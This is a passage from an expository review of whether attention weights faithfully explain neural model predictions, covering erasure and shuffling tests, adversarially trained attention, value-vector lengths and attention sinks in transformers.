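| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.8 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 3.6 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 5.3 | 87.1 |
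| Yelp | 8.9 | 3.4 | 87.7 |

Removing the most heavily weighted sentence from an Amazon review affects the prediction less often than one might expect, given that reviews in this dataset have only about four sentences. Serrano and Smith explain this partly by the evidence being spread out. A question about sports, for example, may mention sports in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

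Because evidence can be spread across several inputs, Serrano and Smith erased sets of attention weights. They erased weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed, and recorded the fraction erased. A good ranking should change the decision after only a few erasures. The ideal standard would be the smallest set that changes the decision, but finding it requires trying every subset. They instead compared the ranking by attention weight with three others: a random ranking, a ranking by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and a ranking by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

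Ranking by attention usually did better than the random order but often did clearly worse than ranking by gradient. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller decisive set than the attention ranking in more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a review has three sentences with one-number values, and a negative average means an unfavourable verdict. (The numbers are made up.)

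| Sentence | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | −3 | −0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |

The average is −0.6, so the verdict is unfavourable. Sentence A has the largest weight, but it pushes the average towards a favourable verdict. Erasing A and rescaling the remaining weights moves the average to −2.2, which makes the verdict more strongly unfavourable. Erasing B as well leaves only C, with an average of −1, so erasing sentences in order of attention weight doesn't change the verdict while any sentence remains. Ranking by gradient puts B first, because the gradient with respect to a weight depends on which way that sentence's value pushes the decision. Erasing B alone moves the average to +0.43, which makes the verdict favourable.

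Attention weights are never negative, so they can't separate evidence for a decision from evidence against it, and the test favours rankings that can. Serrano and Smith concede that someone might reasonably call an input important if it pushes strongly towards any class, and by that definition A's large weight isn't a mistake. Ranking by gradient also has a flaw, because it can put a sentence with an extreme value and a tiny weight first. In 14 of the 24 models, removing only the item ranked first by gradient changed the decision less often than removing only the item ranked first by attention. Ranking by gradient did better overall because of documents where several items had to be removed to change the decision.

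The encoder also made a large difference here. In word-level models with recurrent encoders, the decision often stayed the same until nearly every word's weight had been erased, even in texts of hundreds of words. It changed much sooner with convolutional encoders, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally ranked words at least as well as the gradient did. Serrano and Smith concluded that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few words over many vectors, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion about their own results. But this spreading doesn't fully account for attention's shortcomings, because erasing weights tests the vectors themselves, and in models with an encoder, ranking by the gradient still produced smaller sets of vectors whose removal changed the decision.

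### Is removal a fair standard?

Jain and Wallace cautioned that their measures are not ground truth. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes a stronger version of this caveat from Neely and colleagues, who argued that testing attention by its agreement with another measure makes sense only if that measure is close to ideal. When they compared a range of attribution methods in 2021, they found little correlation among them. A low correlation with attention could therefore come from flaws in the other measure. Chaszczewicz also cites Vashishth and colleagues, who objected in 2019 that the early studies had concentrated on one type of language task and argued that attention explains more in others.

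Removing an input measures a real effect on the model, but it can miss an input that the model uses when another input carries the same evidence. In the leave-one-out formula above, if a sentence's value vector equals the weighted average, then $c - v_i$ is zero and erasing the sentence changes nothing, even if its weight is 0.9. Two sentences that both identify a question as about sports would each get a score of zero, although removing both could change the answer. Shapley values handle this case better because each sentence is added before the other in some orders. If either sentence is enough on its own, each gets half the credit.

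The same can happen in XHGP when two people walk side by side. Deleting one may barely change the forecast, but that would not mean the model ignores pedestrians.

Another problem is that a text with words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that this matters because people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but a model's response to strange inputs depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Earlier critics had objected that one cannot tell whether the model's confidence fell because information was gone or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues see no such ambiguity for a particular trained model, since replacing the words changed its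 prediction.

They illustrate this with a model that judges the sentiment of single words. To score a word, one replaces it with a special mask symbol and measures the change in the output. The symbol never occurred in the sentiment training data, so the model's output for it is more or less arbitrary. Say the model gives "good" a 0.95 probability of being favourable and "bad" 0.05. If it happens to give the mask 0.9, "good" gets an importance of 0.05 and "bad" gets 0.85. A second model, trained from a different random start, might give the mask 0.1 and make "good" the important word, with exactly the same outputs for both real words. (The probabilities are invented.)

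Hase and colleagues' proposed remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts. For each text in a training batch, they added a copy with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the models handled missing words much better. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a set of interventions and the model was trained to handle them. Standard removal tests on ordinary models do not meet the second condition.

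This remedy doesn't help someone who must explain a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) make this point in *ICE* about a related method that adapts the model to incomplete inputs before testing it. They instead leave the model unchanged and vary how they remove words.

*Noiser* (2025), a paper on attribution in language models, objects to all-or-nothing removal for a different reason. Such tests treat all the removed words alike, whatever their scores. *Noiser* therefore uses softer tests that Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023, which randomly hide parts of each word's vector in proportion to its score. These tests take every word's score into account, though a partly hidden vector may be just as unfamiliar to the model as text with words removed.

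### Tests on transformers

The 2019 experiments used small classifiers with one or two attention layers. Large language models have hundreds of attention heads, and the simplest way to get one score per input is to average its weights across the heads.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested how well such averages predict the effect of removing parts of a text. They removed random sets of words or sentences, recorded how probable the model's original answer remained, and correlated this probability with the total score of the remaining parts. Averaged attention predicted the effects poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Earlier work had found it accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learned how much to rely on each head, attention predicted the effects about as well as methods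 that repeat many removals for every new text. The weights evidently contain more information about influence than their plain average does.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, ran a similar test on four models that reason in words about an image. They blocked attention to regions of the image in every layer and head, and measured the drop in the probability of the text that the model had written. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was:

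| Scores | Rank correlation, average for each of the four models |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.29–0.31 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40–0.41 |
| Gradient | 0.62–0.64 |
| Learned weighting of heads | 0.70–0.72 |

Random scores would normally have a correlation of about zero with anything, but here they reached about 0.30, so the 0.40 for attention is better read as 0.10 above chance than as moderate agreement. Blocking the five regions that each method ranked highest gave a similar result. The log-probability of the text fell by about 0.3 for averaged attention, about 0.8 for gradients, and a little over 0.1 for random choices.

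In *Contribution Weights* (2026), Cunningham and Cirone compared four ways of ranking tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read, in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They removed a token by setting its value vector to zero in each layer, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Raw attention was the worst of the four rankings. The other three also used the value vectors, and the best used both the vectors' length and direction.

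That comparison deliberately leaves out some tokens, such as the first token of a text, which language models often give a great deal of attention whatever it is. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention on average but makes up only 14% of the attention layers' output by Cunningham and Cirone's measure. When they allowed such tokens to be removed, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse almost at once.

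Cunningham and Cirone take the collapse as evidence against attention, since it ranks meaningless tokens as the most critical. But the ranking was right if importance is measured by removal, because removing anything else did less damage. The first token seems to be part of how the model operates, and the model had never had to run without it. Whether its large weight is a mistake depends on whether the question is what keeps the model working or which words led to its answer.

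Basu and Chakraborty showed how much the answer can depend on how words are removed. Using seven language models and four tasks, they kept the 20% of words that attention or the gradient ranked highest, and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts. They counted how often the chosen words preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size. An uninformative ranking would do so about 50% of the time.

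For Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention won 86.4% of comparisons when the researchers deleted the other words but only 42.6%, worse than chance, when they replaced them, although the ranking of words was the same. For Qwen 2.5 on this task, both tests gave about 77%. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, changing the method moved attention's score across 55%, the researchers' threshold for positive evidence. Deletion doesn't always give the higher score. For Llama-3.2 on long film reviews, attention won 71.3% of comparisons with deletion and 91.8% with replacement, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review leaves little that resembles a text.

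The gradient, which did well in Serrano and Smith's experiments, did worse than attention here on short review sentences. When words were deleted, it did worse than attention in all seven models. It also produced 14 of the 18 rankings that did worse than random words, often because it ranked a word such as "a" first. The two experiments use different gradients. Serrano and Smith take the gradient with respect to the attention weights, which apply to vectors inside the model, while Basu and Chakraborty rank the input words.

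Basu and Chakraborty also measured how plausible the rankings were by comparing them with the words that people had marked as reasons for the correct answer. In the three models they checked, a ranking's plausibility had no detectable relation to how well it did in the removal test.

Some of the disagreement between these experiments arises because they hold different things fixed. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution should state which inputs are eligible for credit, which output it explains and what stays the same, and that any test should change those inputs and measure that output. Jain and Wallace's gradients kept the attention weights fixed, whereas their leave-one-out scores let the model compute new ones. Serrano and Smith kept the encoder's vectors fixed. In a traffic model, for example, erasing a pedestrian's weight in the last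 attention layer leaves whatever the pedestrian has already added to the vectors of nearby cars, whereas deleting the pedestrian from the input removes that too, so the first test can show a small effect and the second a large one.

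## If other weights give the same prediction, does attention explain nothing?

The second argument in *Attention is not Explanation* assumes that very different attention weights should give a different prediction (the exclusivity condition). Jain and Wallace tested this on trained models by replacing the attention weights, keeping the encoder's vectors fixed, and rerunning only the output layer. The output often barely changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that no trained model had produced the replacement weights, and that a prediction can have more than one explanation.

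### Shuffled weights and searched-for weights

The model gives the hostile film review a 0.01 probability of being favourable, and its attention map highlights "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that highlights "was" instead and still gives a probability of 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. When they randomly shuffled the review's weights among its words, the median change in the output was 0.006.

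They shuffled the attention weights of each test text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They measured this change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. With two classes, this equals the change in the probability of either class. For many texts the median change was small even though one word had a very large weight, which is when an attention map seems to show most clearly which word mattered.

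They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the output nearly unchanged. For original weights $\alpha$ and new weights $\tilde\alpha$, the search maximizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i \ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \tilde\alpha_i \ln\frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{\alpha_i + \tilde\alpha_i}{2}$$

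and accepts only weights that change the output by at most 0.01 in classification or 0.05 in question answering. The divergence is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for two maps that have no words in common. If some of the weight stays where it is and the rest moves to words that had none, the divergence is 0.69 times the share that moved. Swapping the weights of "fine" and "dull" in the toy review gives only 0.10.

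For many texts, the search got close to 0.69. Texts with one dominant weight were slightly harder to manipulate, but every dataset had many exceptions. In the eight examples that Jain and Wallace print from different datasets, the output moved by 0.001 to 0.006.

The clearest exception was recognizing diabetes from a discharge summary. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not move far from the original weights. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave the same answer. Jain and Wallace's explanation is again that a few words decide the answer, so the prediction fails if those words lose their weight. A summary of a patient without diabetes has no such words, so it makes little difference how the model divides its attention.

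Questions about CNN articles were another exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights had a considerable effect on the outputs for these questions, and that in the printed question-answering examples, the alternative weights found by search moved to another occurrence of the correct answer. One example asks where Sandra is, and the text says that John and Sandra both travelled to the garden. A map that highlights the other "garden" still marks the correct answer, though in the wrong sentence.

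These exceptions fit a pattern that Vashishth's team found, according to Bibal and colleagues. When the input is a single text, as in sentiment classification, attention acts much like a gate on each vector and explains little. In translation and in tasks that compare two texts, changing the weights made models significantly worse. But the pattern doesn't always hold, since one of Jain and Wallace's eight examples is a sentence pair, and its output changed by only 0.002.

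In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied this question in models that generate text. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head, which raised the attention on those words by 16% to 24%. Retrieval of earlier context did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models, and the effects in two other models were harmful or mixed. This change to attention was much smaller than Jain and Wallace's. In one model, average attention at a distance of five tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and Dangal and Shakya did not check whether it also rose at the longer distances where they found no effect on behaviour.

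### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the experiments that replaced the attention weights. Their main objection is that a network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its other parameters. People took the weights for an explanation because the model had learned to produce them, and it did not learn to produce the ones substituted by hand. To show that different weights are a serious alternative, one would need a trained model that produces such weights itself across a whole dataset.

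Jain and Wallace instead searched for alternative weights separately for each text, which made them easy to find. An average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust, and only one probability has to stay the same. By this reasoning, a motion forecast should leave less room for alternatives, because the focal agent may have only a handful of neighbours and the output is several paths with many coordinates each. But all those coordinates could still be insensitive to the weights.

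Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the demand that an explanation be exclusive. They write that attention scores provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledged that a prediction might have several plausible explanations and said that a model should then highlight all of them, but they allowed that others might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

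Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests instead of settling the matter by definition. They used six of the original classification datasets and the same kind of recurrent network, an LSTM.

### Does the model need attention at all?

For their simplest test, they trained models whose attention weights were always equal, so that each text's vector was a plain average. They argue that if such a model does as well as one with learned attention, the task can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. They scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of texts labeled positive that are positive, and the share of positive texts that the model finds.

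| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

They dropped the two news datasets from their remaining experiments and kept SST as a borderline case.

The small gap in F1 between AG News models with and without learned attention weakens Jain and Wallace's evidence from news articles, but it doesn't make attention maps more useful there. Some maps from the learned-attention model will still highlight a single word, and a viewer can't tell from them that another model does almost as well without learned weights. However, the test compares two separately trained models. The one with learned attention might depend heavily on its weights even if the other manages without them, so the small gap is a reason for caution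 about the maps but doesn't prove them wrong.

More recent work finds the same dependence on the task in transformers. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) replaced attention with random mixing weights that never changed during training and were the same for every text. Some of these weights can be negative, unlike ordinary attention weights. The model classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews with 92.56% accuracy, compared with 90.55% for a standard transformer. But when it had to look up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs, its accuracy was 11.24%, compared with 100% for the standard model.

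Heads within a single model also differ. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) took the quarter of a small language model's heads whose weights varied least from text to text, and replaced those weights with fixed patterns halfway through training. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 0.77%. Choosing heads at random nearly doubled the increase. An attention map from one of the low-variation heads looks nearly the same whatever the input, so it can't show why the model treated two texts differently.

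### How much do the weights vary between training runs?

The search results are hard to interpret without knowing how much attention weights vary from one training run to another. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with the same design and data but different random starting points, and measured how far their attention weights diverged from the original model's.

On SST, the weights varied surprisingly little between runs, so Jain and Wallace's alternatives were unusual there. On Diabetes, the weights for patients without the disease already varied widely between runs. Finding very different weights for these patients is therefore less impressive.

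If retraining produces an equally good model with a different attention map, the map can't reliably show which words matter for the task. Each map might still be faithful to the model that produced it, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. We therefore can't determine whether either map is faithful by comparing training runs.

### Can the weights guide a simpler model?

Wiegreffe and Pinter next took the weights from a trained LSTM and gave them to a simpler network that processes each word separately. This network had to use the given weights to average its word representations, but learned everything else itself. If the weights were arbitrary, they should have been no more useful than equal weights.

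| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

(The figures are F1 scores. The last row belongs to the fourth test.)

On all four datasets, the LSTM's weights worked better than both uniform weights and the weights the simple network learned for itself. The advantage over uniform weights is large on Diabetes but only about 0.01 on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights contain some measure of each word's importance that doesn't depend on the model.

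The result refutes the idea that trained weights are arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that they are faithful, because the test measures whether the weights help a different model get the correct answer, a standard that Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. The weights could also carry some information about the LSTM's prediction. The LSTM processed the whole text before computing them, so it might, for instance, tend to put weight on a favourable word whenever the whole review was favourable. That would help the simple network even if the LSTM's prediction depended on something else.

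### Can one train a model to attend differently?

The last test supplies what Wiegreffe and Pinter had found missing from the original experiments, a trained model that produces the alternative weights itself. They trained a second LSTM, which they call an adversary, to imitate the predictions of the original while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. For each text, training minimizes

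$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model, TVD is the total variation distance between their predictions, and KL is another measure of how far two sets of weights diverge. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on attending differently. Since one set of parameters has to work for every text, the adversary has far less freedom than a separate search for each text.

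The table shows the most accurate adversaries among those whose weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average. The last column gives the prediction difference for a model trained only to imitate the original, with $\lambda = 0$.

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Divergence of weights | Prediction difference | Prediction difference, imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
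| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

A divergence of 0.405 to 0.514 is equivalent to moving 58% to 74% of the weight to words that previously had none. Yet the adversaries were about as accurate as the originals, and their predictions differed by at most 0.009 more than those of a pure imitator. These figures support Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title suggests, because they show that trained models can have very different attention maps and nearly the same predictions.

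When Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed the Diabetes adversary to nearly the maximum divergence, its F1 fell to about 0.64, below that of the uniform model. On IMDB it fell only to about 0.89, and on SST they could change the weights almost freely. The separate searches for each text had found more extreme weights with less change to the predictions, so Wiegreffe and Pinter say those searches considerably exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the separate search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary spread its weight over several.

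Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the simple network the weights of adversaries trained to diverge further, by about 0.6. As the earlier table shows, these weights were worse guides than the ordinary LSTM's on every dataset except Anemia, perhaps because the Anemia adversary had diverged less and so kept more of the useful pattern. On SST and IMDB, the adversaries' weights were also much worse than uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the poor guidance as evidence that ordinary attention had learned something that the adversaries had lost.

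The IMDB adversary made a poor guide, but it classified reviews slightly better than the original model, with an F1 of 0.905 against 0.902, so it had lost nothing it needed for the task. An LSTM can carry information from the important words to other positions, and the adversary presumably put its weight on those positions. Its attention weights would then be useless to a network that sees each word alone, and just as misleading to a person who takes them to show which words matter.

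We cannot judge from a model's accuracy whether its attention map highlights the words it uses. Ordinary training does not reward unusual attention, so an ordinary model's map may well be better than that of a model trained to produce it, but that needs checking. Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can put little attention on features it still uses, as Bibal and colleagues report.

### Jain's answer and later positions

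Jain answered an early version of the critique in a blog post, which Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) summarized in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* He agreed that researchers should study the trained attention mechanism rather than a single map, but asked why they then present maps of a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. He added that he and Wallace had assumed explanations must be faithful and had not made this clear enough.

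Wiegreffe and Pinter had already conceded that the exclusivity condition is well defined if "explanation" means an understanding of how the whole model gets from inputs to outputs. They said that analysing attention does not give that understanding if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for one prediction. They also did not claim that attention explains predictions in general. In AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they caution against "a one-size-fits-all stance" and invite researchers to run the tests on their own tasks.

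By 2023 Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that both search procedures had found alternative weights and that the answer depends on the dataset and the model. They still offered two readings of one result from the trained adversaries. One is that attention was hard to manipulate, because prediction differences rose quickly as the weights diverged. The other is that attention was easy to manipulate, because those differences stayed small and weights varied widely between training runs.

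According to Bibal and colleagues, researchers disagree more sharply about replacing the weights than about the correlations. They place Ju and colleagues on Wiegreffe and Pinter's side, because Ju's team holds that a model with manipulated weights is no longer a trained model, so manipulating it is meaningless. By contrast, Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of LSTMs on several tasks, found that the predictions changed little and concluded that the weights were not faithful. Liu and colleagues thought the debate was premature without an agreed definition of explanation.

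Grimsley and colleagues argue that attention shouldn't be treated as a cause, because the link between the attention layer and the output can't be isolated from the rest of the model. Experimenters can change only the attention weights, as Jain and Wallace did, but the result also depends on the vectors that the encoder supplied.

### What each side has to assume

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. They link Jain and Wallace to the assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if it reasons similarly. Under that assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. The attention mechanism does not do this when experimenters replace its weights and get the same output for the same text. A trained model computes exactly one set of attention weights for a text (leaving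 aside any randomness in how it runs), and the experimenters supplied the other.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, summarizes the critique as showing that a model's output does not uniquely identify its attention weights. That is accurate, but it would be a serious problem only for someone who had to infer the weights from the output, and anyone with access to the model can read them directly. To conclude that attention is unfaithful, Jain and Wallace must also assume that a faithful explanation rules out every alternative. That requirement is too strong. If a review contains two damning sentences and a model uses one of them, an explanation that names that sentence is true even if the other would have led to the same prediction.

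The shuffling test does not need this premise, and it remains valid even though the weights belong to a trained mechanism. A viewer who sees one word highlighted in an attention map may conclude that the output depended on that word having the weight. Moving the weight elsewhere tests this belief, whether or not the model would ever have moved it. If 100 random shufflings leave the output unchanged, the output did not depend much on which vector got which weight. The vectors may still matter a great deal, for instance if each one already contains the information needed for the prediction. Weights found by search are weaker evidence, because a search over 179 weights may find a rare combination that preserves the output even when most changes would alter it.

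The argument against attention from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries depends on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. If this were true, two models with the same predictions and different attention maps would prove that attention is unfaithful, and an adversary and the model it imitates come close to being such a pair. But the assumption is doubtful, because one classifier might count insults and another exclamation marks, and they could still agree on every review in a test set. The adversary may work differently from the original model, and each map could be faithful to its own model.

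The claim that attention gives *an* explanation needs a premise too. If the explanation only has to be plausible, the claim needs testing on people, which neither team did. If it has to be faithful, the defender must show that the model used the highlighted words, not just that several explanations can be true. In the film review, "was" is hardly a second reason to call the film bad. The vector at "was" probably carries information from elsewhere in the review, and the vector at "waste" could too.

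Jain and Wallace's title is therefore stronger than their evidence. Their results better support a more modest statement near the end of the paper, that because alternative weights yield equivalent predictions, one cannot conclude that a model made a prediction *because* it attended to its inputs in a particular way. The Diabetes results show that one can still reasonably draw that conclusion for some predictions, after checking that changing the weights changes the output.

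## Why can an input's weight differ from its influence?

An attention weight multiplies a value vector, so an input's contribution to the average depends on both the weight and the vector. Suppose one input has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5. Their contributions have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5. The second input contributes over five times as much as the first, although its weight is one-ninth as large.

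The size of the value vector is one reason a weight can mislead. Other reasons are the rule that weights sum to 1, what the vectors contain, and the connections that carry information around an attention layer.

### The length of the value vector

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in BERT, an early transformer language model from Google. They ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through its 144 heads and recorded each weight along with the length of the vector it multiplies. They measured the vector after the head's output matrix because that is the form in which it is summed across heads. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, which is a modest correction to the weight for most words.

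A token's influence depends on the length of its vector as well as its weight, and accounting for length makes a large difference for a few special tokens. BERT's input has a marker at the start and a separator after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that these tokens and punctuation marks receive large weights, yet changing the weight on the separators hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators' vectors are short, and shortest where the weights are largest. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the start marker, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for everything else. A separator's short vector largely offsets its large weight, so even a separator with a very large weight may add very little.

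BERT also reduces the influence of common words, mostly through their vectors rather than their weights. More common words tend to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's weight has almost no relation to how common it is (0.06). Excluding special tokens and punctuation, the figures are 0.69 and 0.28.

The lengths also helped with translation, the task attention was first used for. In a German-to-English model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to a German one by the largest attention weight, and separately by the longest weighted vector. The matches based on vector length agreed better with alignments made by people.

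However, an input with a long vector can change the average without changing the prediction. For example, if the output layer uses only the first entry of the average, an input with the value vector (0, 5) has no effect on the prediction, whatever its weight. XHGP's value vectors can also differ in length and direction, but the pictures that Carrasco Limeros and colleagues draw from its attention scores include neither.

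### Weights that have to go somewhere

Clark's team suggested that an attention head puts large weights on separators when the text contains nothing relevant to that head. Softmax weights must sum to 1, so the head can't give every input a weight of zero, but it can put most of the weight on a token whose value vector is near zero. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a token that receives a large weight regardless of its content.

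Suppose a head should add nothing, and ordinary tokens have value vectors of length 1. If the head puts 0.95 of its weight on a sink whose value vector has length 0.02, and 0.05 on everything else, its output has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069. The sink then has the strongest line on the attention map because putting weight there keeps the head's output small. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that if the sink takes all the weight, the output is the sink's value vector, so adding exactly nothing requires that vector to be all zeros.

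Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks require a model to form an attention sink. In his task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Suppose a one-layer model did this almost perfectly without a sink. Wherever the output had to be zero, some ordinary tokens would still get a sizeable weight, so their value vectors would have to be close to zero. But then the model couldn't use those vectors to compute the average at the trigger. It must therefore put nearly all the weight on the first token, which has no content of its own, at every position except the trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink in at least one layer, at one or more positions.

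The proof depends on the weights having a fixed total. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that replaces softmax with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and does not fix the total. This model solves the task with no weight on the first token. The small models he trained behaved the same way, forming sinks with softmax but not with ReLU.

Heads in large models do something similar. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, studied a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The apostrophe had the longest value vector of those they plotted, and the start marker had the shortest. In Meta's Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token.

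Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they stop a deep network from blending all its tokens. They changed one word of a Gemma prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the model's vectors when they removed the start marker.

Researchers still disagree about whether a sink contributes anything to the output. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that the sink's short value vector is not redundant and acts as a bias shared by all outputs. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes measurements that fit this view, in which the sinks' weighted vectors have nearly the same sum at every position. Cunningham and Cirone found that the sink's vector points away from those of other tokens, and argue that it plays a more active role by cancelling the small, unwanted contributions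 that would otherwise add up from many weakly weighted tokens.

These accounts explain why removing a sink can wreck a model, as it did in Cunningham and Cirone's experiments. But a sink's weight still doesn't explain why the model gave a particular answer. Even when it is essential to the computation, an offset that is the same for every input can't explain why the model treated two inputs differently.

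Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested ten models that answer questions about pictures. They counted an image patch as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and got at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention on the image were spread evenly. Seven of the models had strong sinks. In four of these, at the layer where the sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the output, measured by vector length.

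The team then changed the sinks' key vectors so that they no longer attracted attention, and left the value vectors alone.

| Model | Most-attended patch lies on the object, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 41% | 73% | 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 72% | 71% | 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 16% | 50% | 50% |

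After the change, the attention maps looked far more sensible, but the answers were nearly the same. The attention on the object barely changed. Most of the attention taken from the image sinks went to a sink in the text, and the object stood out only because the image sinks no longer appeared in the maps.

The other three models with strong sinks belong to Google's Gemma-4 family, and their attention weights do reflect influence. Most Gemma-4 layers can attend only to nearby tokens, so the question's tokens can't attend to the text's sink, and a few image patches serve as sinks instead. Zhang and colleagues found that these patches have value vectors of ordinary length and dominate the output of their layers. One cannot tell from the attention weights alone which kind of sink a map shows.

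Some attention layers don't need a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes designs that multiply a head's output by a gate, a number computed from the input. A head can then add nothing by closing the gate, which removes the reason for a sink. But an input's influence then depends on the gate as well as the weight, so even an input with a large weight has no influence through that head when the gate is closed.

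XHGP has neither a gate nor an empty token. The nearby vehicles' object weights sum to 1 even if none of those vehicles matters to the forecast. The type weights can shift attention to the focal agent's own vector, but not all of it, because the scoring rule keeps every group's weight above zero.

### A weight has no sign

Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap of the weights for "fine but dull" shows the two adjectives in shades of the same colour, although they push a sentiment model's prediction in opposite directions.

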